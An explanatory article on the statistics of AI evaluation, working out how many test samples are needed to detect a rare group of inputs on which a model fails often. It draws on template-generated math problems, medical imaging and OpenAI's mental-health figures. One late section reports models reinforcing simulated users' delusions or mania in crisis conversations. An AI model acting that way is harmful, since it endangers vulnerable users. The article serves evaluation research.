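# How many evaluation samples are needed to detect a rare group of inputs on which a model often fails

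## What does an evaluation estimate, and what is a rare high-failure region?

To evaluate an AI model, an evaluator gives it a set of inputs, grades each response and reports how often the model failed. For a language model, a program that writes text in reply to a prompt, the inputs might be mathematics problems, customers' questions or requests that the model ought to refuse. No evaluator can try everything that users will type, so the reported failure rate is an estimate from a sample. A model may fail half the time on some narrow kind of input, such as questions in one dialect, and do well almost everywhere else. If that kind makes up one input in a thousand, a test of three hundred inputs will probably contain none of it. Calculating how large a test must be to reveal the weakness requires probability and a simplified description of what an evaluator does.

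### The evaluation as a random sample

In that picture, the evaluator draws n inputs independently from a fixed probability distribution, the *test distribution*. The model answers each input once, and the evaluator grades each answer pass or fail without error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) likewise treats benchmark questions as a random draw from a large, unseen population. The evaluation estimates the *average failure rate* p, the probability that the model fails on an input drawn from the test distribution. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) defines the same quantity as the share of wrong responses in an infinite sequence of random inputs.

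*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, calls this population figure generalized accuracy and distinguishes it from benchmark accuracy, the score on one fixed list of questions. A list of 500 questions may contain none from a kind that makes up a thousandth of the population. The model's failures on that kind then lower its generalized accuracy but not its benchmark accuracy.

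If the model fails on k of the n inputs, the evaluator estimates p by k/n. Another draw of n inputs would give a somewhat different k. Since every draw has the same probability p of ending in failure, and the draws are independent, k follows the binomial distribution:

P(k failures) = C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k) is the probability of one particular sequence of k failures and n − k passes, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n samples fail. The count k has mean np and standard deviation √(np(1 − p)). Dividing this standard deviation by n gives √(p(1 − p)/n), the *standard error* of the estimate k/n, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true failure rate p.

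If p = 0.01 and n = 1,000, the evaluator should expect 10 failures, and the standard error is √(0.01 × 0.99/1,000) ≈ 0.0031, or about three failures in the thousand. About one in eight such evaluations will have exactly 10 failures. About 96% will have between 4 and 16, giving an estimated failure rate between 0.4% and 1.6%.

Because n is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many inputs. Measuring very low failure rates precisely therefore takes a very large number of inputs. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that measuring a rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million takes about ten million. The evaluator also doesn't know p and must use k/n instead, which works badly when failures are few. With no failures, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly suggests certainty, as Bowyer,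 Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Position*. A confidence bound, the largest failure rate that the data do not reject, is better in that case.

Independence is an assumption about how the evaluator collected the inputs, and real benchmarks often violate it. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small mathematics model on school problems generated from templates, where variants of one template differ in their names and numbers. The standard deviation of the score across draws was 2.7 percentage points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with 100 problems from ten templates. The model mostly passes or fails variants of a template together, so a hundred variants carry far less information than a hundred unrelated problems. Likewise, if the weakness lies in one template, an evaluator who samples ten templates has ten chances to find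 it, regardless of how many variants of each they add.

### The region

A *region* is a set of inputs on which the model fails much more often than elsewhere. The following quantities describe it, with values for a running example.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | region mass | probability that an input drawn from the test distribution falls in the region | 0.001 |
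| q | regional failure rate | probability of failure, given an input in the region | 0.5 |
| b | background failure rate | probability of failure, given an input outside the region | 0.01 |
| p | average failure rate | probability of failure over the whole test distribution | 0.01049 |

Every input lies either inside the region or outside it, so ε, q and b determine p:

p = εq + (1 − ε)b = 0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.01 = 0.01049

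In a million inputs, about 1,000 fall in the region, and 500 of those fail. Of the 999,000 outside it, 9,990 fail. Even with a region mass of only 0.001, a service that answers ten million requests a day with the same mix of inputs would receive 10,000 requests from the region each day and fail on 5,000 of them. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that large-scale use can make low-probability events eventually certain.

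A region is worth finding when its members share a property, such as a topic, an accent or a number in the question, that someone could use to predict failures. The property need not have been named yet or labeled in the test set. Without this requirement, the definition of a region is too broad. If a model always gives the same answer to the same input, the set of all inputs it gets wrong is a region with q = 1 and b = 0, but knowing this isn't useful.

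Software testers have worked with a similar idea for decades. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (2020) distinguishes a faulty program's failure rate, the proportion of possible inputs that make it fail, from its failure pattern, which is where those inputs lie. Both are fixed before testing starts, but the tester knows neither. *Identification of Failure Regions for Programs with Numeric Inputs* (2020) defines a failure region as a group of failing inputs that cluster together, and it cites several earlier studies that independently found such clustering. An ordinary program that fails on an input generally fails on it every time, so q = 1 inside a failure region and the region's size ε determines the failure rate. A language model can answer the same prompt well once and badly the next time, so q can be below 1 and the rate depends on both ε and q. Prompts also lack the obvious geometry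 of numeric inputs, where a cluster is a block or a strip, so describing a region of prompts requires a guess about what they have in common.

All of these numbers except q and b depend on the test distribution, which may differ from the *deployment distribution*, the distribution of inputs the model receives in use. The region's share of the deployment distribution is the *deployment mass*, ε′. Suppose the region consists of questions in one dialect, and the company then launches its product where many people speak it, so that ε′ = 0.05. With q and b unchanged, the average failure rate in use is 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0345, more than three times the evaluation's estimate. In the OpenAI paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues observe that evaluations before release often use prompts that someone wrote or picked because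 they are likely to cause failures. Such prompts can be good for finding failures, but they give a poor idea of how often failures will happen in use. The researchers instead sample recent real conversations uniformly and have the new model write the next response. This brings the test distribution close to the deployment distribution, at least until users change their habits.

### Two models with the same average

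Two models can have the same overall failure rate of one input in 2,000 but fail on different kinds of inputs. The *even model* fails with probability 0.0005 on every input. The *patchy model* fails half the time inside a region of mass 0.001 and never outside it, so b = 0 and p = 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005. Over a million inputs, each model fails about 500 times. About a thousand of those inputs fall in the region, where the patchy model fails about 500 times and the even model most likely fails once or not at all. The failure count k has the same binomial distribution for both models at any sample size, so an evaluator can tell them apart only by looking at which inputs failed.

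The difference is very large for people whose inputs fall in the region. Someone who makes twenty requests a day, all of them in the region, would see the even model fail about once in a hundred days and the patchy model ten times a day. Everyone else would find the patchy model flawless. Speech recognition is close to this case, since speakers have the same accent in every recording. *Connecting the Dots* (2026) compared successive generations of speech recognition systems on standard and minority varieties of English. It found that word error rate, the usual measure of wrongly transcribed words, can rise for minority accents from one generation to the next, sometimes by as much as 65%. A speaker with such an accent may then be worse off with the new system, whatever its average score.

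In medicine, the region may contain the patients who most need the model to work. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019), named after such unrecognised subsets, examined a model that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, the model scored 0.87 overall, 0.94 on cases with a chest drain and 0.77 on cases without one. Because a chest drain is the common treatment, the model was weakest on untreated patients, for whom a collapsed lung can be fatal. Cases without a drain made up about a fifth of the total, which is far from rare, yet the overall score gave little sign of the problem. Leaderboards seldom help because they rarely report results by subgroup, as *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

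Developers repairing the model have a different reason to care, because one fix may correct many failures that share a cause, while failures with unrelated causes need separate fixes. For example, Kim and colleagues generated many versions of a school problem about mixing sugar and water, and 86% of one small mathematics model's failures came from versions in which the number of cups of water was 1. In those versions, the model added a conversion from cups to teaspoons that the problem had not asked for. This gives a developer a specific error to correct, which the failure rate alone would not identify.

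Even without a fix, people can plan around a known high-failure region, for instance by sending those inputs to a human. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes this point about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps. An agent that fails on the same recognisable tasks every time can have the same accuracy as one whose failures vary from run to run, but developers can take targeted measures only against consistent failures. The comment recommends running each task several times, and the research behind it used five runs per task. Repeated runs show which failures persist, but identifying a region also requires finding what those failures have in common, which is harder.

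### Four tasks

Williams and colleagues divide the problem of detecting a weakness into simulating enough conversations and having an audit sensitive enough to find the misbehaviour in them. For a rare region, it is useful to divide the problem further, because an evaluator may have any of four goals, each of which needs its own number of samples.

**Meeting the region** requires only that at least one of the n inputs falls in it. How hard this is depends on the region mass ε, not on q. In the running example, an evaluation of 1,000 inputs contains one input from the region on average. Many evaluations of that size therefore contain none. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a more extreme example, in which a run of a million samples is unlikely to include a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations.

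**Seeing a failure in the region** is less likely than drawing an input from it, because the model may answer that input correctly and give the evaluator no sign of a problem. The probability of seeing such a failure on each draw is εq, here 0.0005.

**Recognising it as a region** means noticing that certain failures belong together. Suppose an evaluator draws 10,000 inputs. About ten fall in the region and five of those fail, while the inputs outside it contribute about 100 failures. Only five of the roughly 105 failures then share a common cause. If the test set carries a label for the right property, comparing failure rates across labels may be enough to find them, but *BehaviorBox* (2025) notes that it is often hard to know beforehand which groups matter. Without such a label, someone has to sort the failures into groups. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald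 and colleagues (2025) treat this sorting as a task in itself, in which an algorithm proposes errors that may belong together and a human annotator checks them. On several groups of errors in toxic comment classification, their best methods did well with 2–10% of the available information about which comments belonged to the group, which an annotator still had to provide.

Anyone who sorts through 105 failures for long enough will find some description that fits five of them by chance. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) therefore requires that a failure group proposed by someone who has already seen the results be validated separately. In practice, this means testing the group on inputs that were not used to propose it, so the total sample must be larger than the one needed to first notice the group.

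**Measuring the regional failure rate** means estimating q to some stated precision, using only the inputs inside the region. If m of the n inputs fall there, the standard error of the estimate is √(q(1 − q)/m). In the example, about ten of the 10,000 inputs fall in the region, so with q = 0.5 the standard error is √(0.25/10) ≈ 0.16. With ten such inputs, the evaluator would observe a failure rate of 30% or lower, or 70% or higher, about one time in three.

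## Why does the average failure rate barely change?

A region can raise the average only through the inputs that fall in it, and there are few of those. If the region did not exist, the model would fail at the background rate b on every input. Subtracting b from the formula for p gives the shift that the region causes:

p − b = εq + (1 − ε)b − b = ε(q − b)

The region raises the average failure rate by ε(q − b), which is its share of the inputs times its excess failure rate. In the running example, the increase is 0.001 × 0.49 = 0.00049, so the average goes from 1% to 1.049%. Even if the model failed on every input in the region, the average would be only 1.099%. The increase can never be larger than ε, because q cannot exceed 1.

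This ceiling comes from pass/fail grading. If the evaluator measured response time instead, one request that took an hour could visibly raise the average over a thousand requests. *Hypothesis testing for high-dimensional sparse binary regression* (2013) proves more generally that when outcomes are binary and few factors matter, every statistical test is powerless in some settings, however strong the effects.

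The same arithmetic applies when web companies change a feature that few visitors use. The average effect on all users is the effect on those who use the feature, multiplied by their share of all users. *Diluted Treatment Effect Estimation for Trigger Analysis in Online Controlled Experiments* (Deng and Hu, 2015) calls this dilution. Some features of Microsoft's search engine Bing affect less than 0.1% of traffic.

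Multiplying the effect on a group by the group's share can give the wrong overall change when the overall score is an average of averages. In an example from Deng and Hu, a feature shortens one of a user's two sessions by 100 milliseconds and one of another user's ten sessions by 20. Averaging within each user first gives savings of 50 and 2 milliseconds, for an overall average of 26. Multiplying the average saving in affected sessions (60) by the average share of sessions affected (30%) gives 18. The same problem can arise in a benchmark that averages its category scores, because a region confined to a small category counts for more than its share of the questions.

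### How many samples the average needs

With 1,000 inputs, the standard error of the estimated failure rate is about 0.31 percentage points, more than six times the shift of 0.049 points. Suppose the evaluator knows that b is 1% and suspects a problem if at least 16 of the 1,000 inputs fail. A model without the region reaches that count just under 5% of the time, and a model with the region about 7% of the time, so the evaluator would miss the region in about 93 of 100 evaluations. Even a difference forty times as large as this shift can be noise. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluation results, notes that a gap of two percentage points between models on a few thousand questions is often within the noise.

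More inputs help because the standard error shrinks while the shift stays the same. To find how many are enough, the evaluator first chooses the probability of a false alarm when there is no region, here 5%, and the probability α of missing a region that exists, here 20% (80% power). Let z₁ = 1.645 and z₂ = 0.842 be the values that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability 5% and 20%, respectively.

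If there is no region, the observed failure rate has mean b and standard error √(b(1 − b)/n), so a false alarm rate of 5% puts the alarm threshold at b + z₁√(b(1 − b)/n). If there is a region, the observed rate has mean p, and it must exceed the threshold 80% of the time. The threshold must therefore lie z₂ standard errors below p. Both conditions hold when

ε(q − b) = z₁√(b(1 − b)/n) + z₂√(p(1 − p)/n)

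Since p is almost equal to b, the two square roots are almost equal as well. Replacing p by b and solving for n gives

n ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² · b(1 − b) / (ε(q − b))²

For the running example this is 6.18 × 0.0099/0.00049² ≈ 255,000 samples. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page on testing whether a proportion of defective products has changed, keeps the two square roots separate and adds a small correction because failures come in whole numbers. These changes increase the required number to about 260,000. With that many samples, the evaluator expects 2,600 failures without the region and 2,727 with it, and raises the alarm if there are more than 2,683. In the NIST page's own example, about a hundred items are enough to detect a rise in a production line's defect rate from 10% to 20%.

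The table gives the required number of inputs for other values of ε and b, with q = 0.5 and the same error rates.

| Region mass ε | b = 0.001 | b = 0.01 | b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 750 | 3,100 | 35,000 |
| 0.001 | 31,000 | 260,000 | 3.5 million |
| 0.0001 | 2.5 million | 26 million | 350 million |

In most of the table, making the region ten times smaller makes the required evaluation about a hundred times larger. Drawing one input from the region takes 1/ε draws on average, but the number needed to detect the region from the average failure rate grows as 1/ε². Among n inputs there are about nε(q − b) extra failures, while the random variation in the background failures is about √(nb(1 − b)). The extra failures grow in proportion to n, but the variation grows only as √n, so their ratio is proportional to ε√n. If ε falls by a factor of ten, n must rise by a factor of a hundred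 to keep that ratio the same.

The rule holds less well when background failures are very rare. With ε = 0.01 and b = 0.001, the region causes more failures than all the other inputs together, so the average failure rate detects it fairly well. If b were zero, a single failure would prove that something was wrong, and the number of samples needed would grow only as 1/ε. Low failure rates also make small differences between models easier to detect. Kim and colleagues estimated that two small models failed on 0.0254% and 0.0614% of the variants of one school problem, taking the majority answer from 16 attempts. This gap is smaller than the shift in the running example, but about 41,000 inputs per model would be enough to detect it with the same error rates.

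### Comparing two measured models

An evaluator seldom knows b exactly. More often, they test an old and a new version of a model to see whether the new one fails more often, so both results contain sampling error. Miller gives the standard error of a difference between two independent scores as the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. With nearly equal failure rates and n inputs for each model, the squared standard error of the difference is about 2b(1 − b)/n, twice its value when b is known. Each model therefore needs about twice as many inputs, some 520,000, and the whole comparison takes more than a million. The usual formula for comparing two versions of a website contains the same factor of two, which *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) traces to the assumption that both groups have the same variance.

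These figures also assume independent inputs. In a simulation in *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing*, each user of a website made about five visits, and visits by the same user tended to have the same outcome. The formula for independent data gave a sample size of 1,472 visits per group, but the comparison needed 2,246. Using only 1,472 visits per group, from correspondingly fewer users, raised the false alarm rate from 5% to 11%.

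Giving both models the same inputs can reduce the number of inputs needed. Miller shows that this lowers the variance of the difference to the extent that the models tend to fail on the same questions. In the running example, it may not help at all. If every input outside the region has the same 1% chance of failure, the models fail on different background inputs by chance, and using the same inputs doesn't lower the variance. At the other extreme, both models might always fail on exactly the same background inputs. The only disagreements would then come from the region, at a rate of 0.00049 per input, and about 14,000 inputs would give an 80% chance of at least five. Five disagreements all in the same direction would be fairly convincing, since the chance of five coin flips all coming up heads is only 1 in 32. Real pairs of models lie somewhere between these extremes. Any reduction depends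 on matching failures input by input, which is impossible with only the two averages.

Even testing half a million inputs per model would show only that the average failure rate had risen by about 0.05 percentage points. A slightly stricter grader that wrongly failed one more in every 2,000 good answers would raise the measured rate by almost exactly as much as the region does. Automated graders make far more errors than that. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven language models judge whether answers matched a reference, and in one set-up the most accurate was wrong about 5% of the time. Errors at this rate would largely cancel out in a comparison of two versions of a model, but only if the rate stayed constant to within a few hundredths of a percentage point.

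### Rare devices at Netflix

*Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein et al., 2019) describes the same difficulty in Netflix's continuously monitored video service. Engineers deliberately break part of the service for a small random group of users, then compare how often videos start successfully in that group and in a control group. A fault might appear only on one brand of smart television. If very few customers own that brand, the total number of successful starts is unlikely to show the fault, even if none of those customers can watch anything.

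The engineers found that counting errors helps, because errors are rare enough that a small group can noticeably increase them. Suppose the brand accounts for one attempt in a thousand, all of its attempts fail, and 1% of other attempts fail. The fault then lowers the number of successes by 0.1% but raises the number of errors by almost 10%. It changes both counts by the same number, but the success count varies about ten times as much as the error count because the number of people who press play changes from minute to minute.

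Errors posed a different problem because a single device that keeps retrying can produce many of them. If a faulty device happens to be assigned to either group, its errors can look like a real effect. Basiri and colleagues had to substantially raise the error threshold for stopping an experiment. They also considered including more users with rare devices, but were reluctant because those users would then be exposed to more of the deliberate faults.

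*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) describes Netflix's later tests of new software, which compare the whole distribution of a measurement and not only its mean. This helps with loading times, because two versions can have the same mean while one of them is very slow for a few users. It doesn't help with a single pass/fail result, because the distribution of that result depends only on the probability of failure.

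### Why the failure count cannot identify a region

The total count has the same limitation at any sample size. Let r(x) be the probability that the model fails on input x. This function can have any shape. For example, it may be the same everywhere, high in one region, or high on thousands of scattered inputs.

The model answers each randomly drawn input once. The probability that it fails on a given draw is the average of r(x) over the test distribution, which is p by definition. Each result is either a failure or a pass, and the draws are independent, so the total number of failures is exactly Binomial(n, p). This distribution depends on r only through its average.

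It may seem that a region ought to make the count more erratic, because some samples happen to contain several inputs from it and others none. That variation is real, but a second effect cancels it. The variance of the count, divided by n, has three parts:

εq(1 − q) + (1 − ε)b(1 − b) + ε(1 − ε)(q − b)² = p(1 − p)

The first two parts of the variance come from randomness in the model's answers inside and outside the region, and the third comes from randomness in how many inputs fall in the region. In the running example they are 0.00025, 0.00989 and 0.00024, which add up to 0.01038. A model that fails with probability 0.01049 on every input has the same variance, but all of it comes from randomness in the answers.

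Many different regions therefore produce the same distribution of failure counts. With b = 0.01, a region with ε = 0.001 and q = 0.5 gives p = 0.01049. A region half as large in which the model almost always fails (ε = 0.0005, q = 0.99) gives the same p, as does a larger region in which it fails 5.9% of the time (ε = 0.01, q = 0.059). With only the failure counts from a thousand such evaluations, one could estimate p very precisely but could not tell which of the three models produced them.

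The shift in the average is barely detectable in 260,000 inputs. About 260 of those inputs come from the region, and 130 of them fail, compared with the two or three expected at the background rate. Anyone who knew to look at those 260 inputs separately would see the problem immediately. Deng and Hu report that Microsoft requires this kind of separate analysis for any feature that affects less than 20% of traffic, which is possible because the company's logs record which users encountered the feature.

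Asking the model each question more than once also provides information that a count of single answers lacks. The even and patchy models both fail on one input in 2,000. If each model answers a million inputs twice, the patchy model will fail both times on about 250 of them (1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.5²), while the even model probably won't fail both times on any.

Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017) prove in *Learning Populations of Parameters* that, with t answers per input, the failure counts depend only on the first t moments of the failure rates, which are the average rate, the average squared rate and so on up to the average t-th power. One answer per input therefore gives only the average rate. If the model has just two failure rates, q inside the region and b outside, the unknowns are q, b and the region's share of inputs. Zhang and Martinez show that three answers per input are enough, in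 principle, to determine all three.

Those three answers must be independent once the input's failure rate is fixed. More answers are needed if the inputs within each group also differ in how often they fail. If an input always gives the same result, repeating it adds no information. The models that Zhang and Martinez tested came close to this on one of their two sets of questions, where ten repeated judgments of an item carried as much information as one or two independent ones.

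Running the same inputs repeatedly does not by itself show what the failing ones have in common. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) gives some evidence that a prompt's contents help to predict its failures. Its method uses the text of the prompts and the failures seen in a few tries to rank the prompts that have not failed yet. The top tenth of that ranking contained 25% of the hidden failures that further tries uncovered for Qwen 2.5 7B and 19% for Gemma 3n E4B, compared with the 10% expected in a random tenth.

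## Do real models have such regions?

Some real models do have such regions. The clearest evidence comes from small language models on school mathematics, where researchers can generate every variant of a problem, run them all and see which ones the model gets wrong. One of these models has a region much like the running example. The evidence about ordinary use is weaker, because nobody can list everything people type, and tests of rare, sensitive conversations usually concentrate on the ones that models handle badly.

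### A single multiplication

Kim and colleagues built nine templates from problems in GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics questions. Each template has blanks for names, objects and numbers, and filling them in every possible way gives about 100,000 problems. All of a template's problems are equally likely, so a group's mass is its share of the problems. The researchers tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They had each model attempt a problem several times and graded its most common answer, a method called majority voting.

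They then counted the failures for each value of each blank. In each of the three cases they highlight, a single value accounted for more than 80% of the failures. The share was 86% for the problem about cups of water described earlier. For gpt-oss-20b, 82% of the failures on a problem about juggling balls occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. For Gemini, 81% of the failures on a problem about a fruit field occurred when the field's area was 35.

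A value can appear in most failures and still have a low failure rate. The fraction 2/7 is one of 31 possible values, so ε = 1/31 ≈ 0.032. The overall failure rate p of gpt-oss-20b on the juggling problems is between 0.034% and 0.14%, depending on the number of attempts per vote. If 82% of those failures involve 2/7, then the failure rate on questions containing 2/7 is q = 0.82p/ε, or 0.9% to 3.6%, and the model answers nearly all of them correctly. The weakness is probably narrower than 2/7 in general. Kim and colleagues single out the product 84 × 2/7, which the model gave as 12 instead of 24.

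The paper's appendices contain enough data to calculate both ε and q for Gemini on the fruit field problem. The problem gives the field's area, the number of fruits per unit of area and the time between harvests, and asks for the yearly harvest. The area has 9 possible values and the number of fruits per unit of area has 60. For each blank, the paper reports the *total variation distance* between the observed failures and an even spread, which is the share of failures that would have to move to other values to make the spread even. If all failures share a single one of the m possible values, that share is 1 − 1/m.

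The two largest distances for this problem are 0.983 and 0.889, which equal 1 − 1/60 and 1 − 1/9. Nearly all the failures therefore have the same number of fruits and the same area. The paper's sample answers show that this pair is 35 × 43. The model gave the correct product, 1,505, in one of the five attempts printed there. It answered 1,495 three times and 1,455 once.

With 16 attempts per vote, the model fails on 0.0953% of the fruit problems. If all those failures lie in the region, then b is about 0 and

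ε = 1/9 × 1/60 = 1/540 ≈ 0.00185

q = p/ε = 0.000953 × 540 ≈ 0.51

Of the template's 81,000 problems, 150 require computing 35 × 43, and the model gets about 77 of them wrong. Its accuracy is 99.9% over the whole template but only about 49% on this product. This region has about twice the mass of the one in the running example and almost the same regional failure rate.

ε depends on how the researchers wrote the template. If they had allowed 90 areas instead of 9, the region would have been a tenth of the size, and q would not have changed. The study has no data on how often real users ask for 35 × 43, so the deployment mass ε′ is unknown.

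### Scattered failures

Most failures may instead be scattered, with no shared property that would predict them. Majority voting helps separate the two kinds of failure because it removes occasional errors and leaves consistent ones.

Suppose that all of a model's wrong attempts at a problem give the same wrong answer, and that a tie counts as a failure, as it does in the study. If the model errs in 10% of its attempts, increasing the vote from four attempts to 16 cuts the vote's failure rate from about 5% to about 0.006%. If the model errs in 60% of its attempts, the same increase raises the failure rate from 82% to 86%.

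Gemini's results on the fruit problem fit this pattern. Its failure rate was 0.87% with four attempts per vote, 0.13% with eight and 0.095% with 16. Problems that ask for 35 × 43 make up 0.185% of the template, so they can add at most 0.185 percentage points to the failure rate. At least 78% of the failures with four attempts per vote must therefore have come from other problems, but almost none did with 16.

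The same model can have mostly scattered or mostly concentrated failures on the same problems, depending on how many attempts are combined into each answer. Most people ask a chatbot once and take the reply, which is closer to the scattered case. Kim and colleagues expect their method of estimating failure rates, which relies on concentration, to work less well without voting across attempts.

Voting does not always leave failures concentrated in a small region. On a problem about popping corn, Qwen's failure rate fell from 7.8% with four attempts to 4.5% with 16, but the largest distance from an even spread barely changed, from 0.32 to 0.34. Gemini failed on 2.6% of the same problems with 16 attempts, and its largest distance was about 0.21. These failures remain after repeated attempts but are not concentrated on a few values of any blank. They could still follow a rule that involves two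 blanks at once. If a model failed whenever two numbers were both odd or both even, the failures would be spread evenly over the values of each number, so counting them one blank at a time would not reveal the rule.

The distance measure can also exaggerate concentration when failures are few. Twenty failures can cover at most 20 of 60 values, so the distance is at least 0.67 even if the failures are random. Voting leaves fewer failures, and that alone causes some of the increase in distance that Kim and colleagues report. Chance cannot explain the fruit problem, though, where about 77 failures fell on one of 540 possible pairs of numbers.

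The paper reports distances at the highest number of attempts for 17 combinations of model and template. The largest distance is at least 0.9 in six of them and below 0.5 in three. Kim and colleagues left out nine of the 27 combinations because the model did not fail on any of the template's roughly 100,000 problems. They suggest that more testing may reveal patterns there. So far, the finding that failures concentrate applies only to combinations with enough failures to study.

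The study shows that small regions with high failure rates exist and are common among the failures that remain after voting. It can't show how common they are in larger models, which the researchers could not afford to test, or in tasks without a fixed template.

### Conversations about psychosis and mania

Evidence from real use comes mainly from OpenAI. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.01% of messages to ChatGPT, and 0.07% of the people who use it in a given week, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures measure how common the subject is. Messages on it form a region only if the model fails on them much more often than on other messages.

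OpenAI used a separate test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 failed to behave as desired in 73% of them, and the October version in 8%.

OpenAI selected these conversations because they were likely to produce bad responses, so 73% is not the failure rate in ordinary traffic. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company built its hard tests around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, so those models will naturally score badly on these tests.

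The figures can still illustrate how little a serious failure on a rare subject changes the average. With ε = 0.0001 and q = 0.73, and no such failures elsewhere, the average failure rate rises by 0.0001 × 0.73 = 0.000073, or 0.0073 percentage points. An evaluator who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one of these failures needs n random messages such that

(1 − 0.000073)^n = 0.05

which gives n ≈ 41,000. OpenAI published the same kinds of figures for two other subjects, so the calculation extends to them. All the failure rates in this table come from the August version of GPT-5 on tests selected for difficulty.

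| Possible signs of | Share of messages | Failure rate on the hard test | Increase in the average, in percentage points | Random messages for a 95% chance of one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.01% | 73% | 0.0073 | 41,000 |
| Suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.05% | 23% | 0.0115 | 26,000 |
| Emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.03% | 50% | 0.0150 | 20,000 |

The model did worst on psychosis and mania, but this subject affects the average least because so few messages concern it. If q in ordinary traffic were 7.3% instead of 73%, the evaluator would need ten times as many messages, about 410,000.

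The share of messages is also uncertain. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If the company's detector wrongly flagged one ordinary message in 20,000, those errors would make up about 0.005% of all messages, half the reported share.

OpenAI also estimated that failures in challenging mental health conversations fell by 65% in real traffic, less than the drop of about 90% on the hard test.

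Newer figures show a wider gap. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) estimates, from real conversations replayed with each model as in Williams and colleagues' work, that disallowed responses about mental health would fall from 0.03% of all responses with GPT-5.5 to 0.02% with GPT-5.6 Sol, a reduction of roughly 40%. In deliberately difficult conversations with simulated users, the share of rule-breaking responses fell from 18% to 0.9%, a reduction of 95%.

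The 0.03% is a share of all responses, so it corresponds to εq, not q. Dividing it by the earlier estimate of ε, 0.01%, can't give q, the failure rate within the region, because the result is 3 and a probability can't exceed 1. The two figures must cover different kinds of conversation, or the automatic labels must be inaccurate for at least one of them. OpenAI warns that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviours. Its published numbers therefore don't determine q for psychosis and mania in ordinary use.

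Hard tests can also be misleading about whether a model is getting better or worse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which describes an update from August, reports that the share of responses that broke its rules in simulated conversations about self-harm rose from 3.3% with the previous model to 9.9% with the new one. OpenAI saw no such increase when it tried the new model with real users. Either the simulated conversations were unlike real ones, or the trial was too small to detect the change.

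Williams and colleagues compared the two kinds of test more systematically, using types of bad behaviour whose rate in real traffic had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. Tests that replayed ordinary conversations predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for tests made of challenging prompts, which is little better than guessing.

Transluce, an organisation that studies the behaviour of AI models, independently tested 77 versions of AI models in more than 50,000 conversations with 157 simulated users in a mental health crisis. In the results, published in August 2026, the newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for the older GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. These are not rates for real users, because many of the simulated users were deliberately difficult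 cases and automated judges did the scoring.

Still, conversations with delusional users were very probably a region for the older models. A model has almost no opportunity to reinforce a delusion in other conversations, such as a request for a recipe, so the background rate for this failure is close to zero. Conversations with delusional users would therefore count as a region even if q were only a few per cent, far below any of the rates that Transluce found in those models. The size of q in ordinary use is still unknown.

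### Hidden stratification in medical images

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, who found the weakness on untreated collapsed lungs, had described the problem in medical imaging several years earlier. They introduced the term *hidden stratification* for unrecognised subsets within a labelled class. For example, the label "lung cancer" covers solid and partly solid tumours, which look different on a scan.

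For two other tasks, the researchers had a radiologist label subclasses and then scored existing kinds of model on each subclass. The hip fracture results are the share of fractures that the model detected. The limb X-ray results use the same scale as the collapsed-lung scores, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is random guessing.

| Task | Result for all cases | Subclass | Share of cases | Result for the subclass |
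|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hip fracture | 0.981 | Subtle fractures | 6% | 0.900 |
| Hip fracture | 0.981 | Cervical fractures (neck of the thigh bone) | 13% | 0.911 |
| Abnormal limb X-ray | 0.91 | Degenerative joint disease | 43% | 0.76 |
| Abnormal limb X-ray | 0.91 | Metal hardware | 11% | 0.98 |

Rare subclasses were not always the hardest. Metal hardware appeared in only 11% of abnormal limb X-rays, but it is easy to see, and the model did better on those images than on the rest. Degenerative joint disease was much more common and gave the worst result. Labeling errors may explain part of that result. The original labels marked only 60% of these cases as abnormal, so a model that correctly called one of the other 40% abnormal would be scored as wrong.

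For hip fractures, the failure rate on subtle cases was 10%, compared with 1.9% overall. The test set contained 38 subtle fractures, so the model missed about four of them. With q = 0.1 and m = 38, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9/38) ≈ 0.05, which is half the failure rate. The difference from the overall rate was statistically significant, but the estimate of q is quite uncertain.

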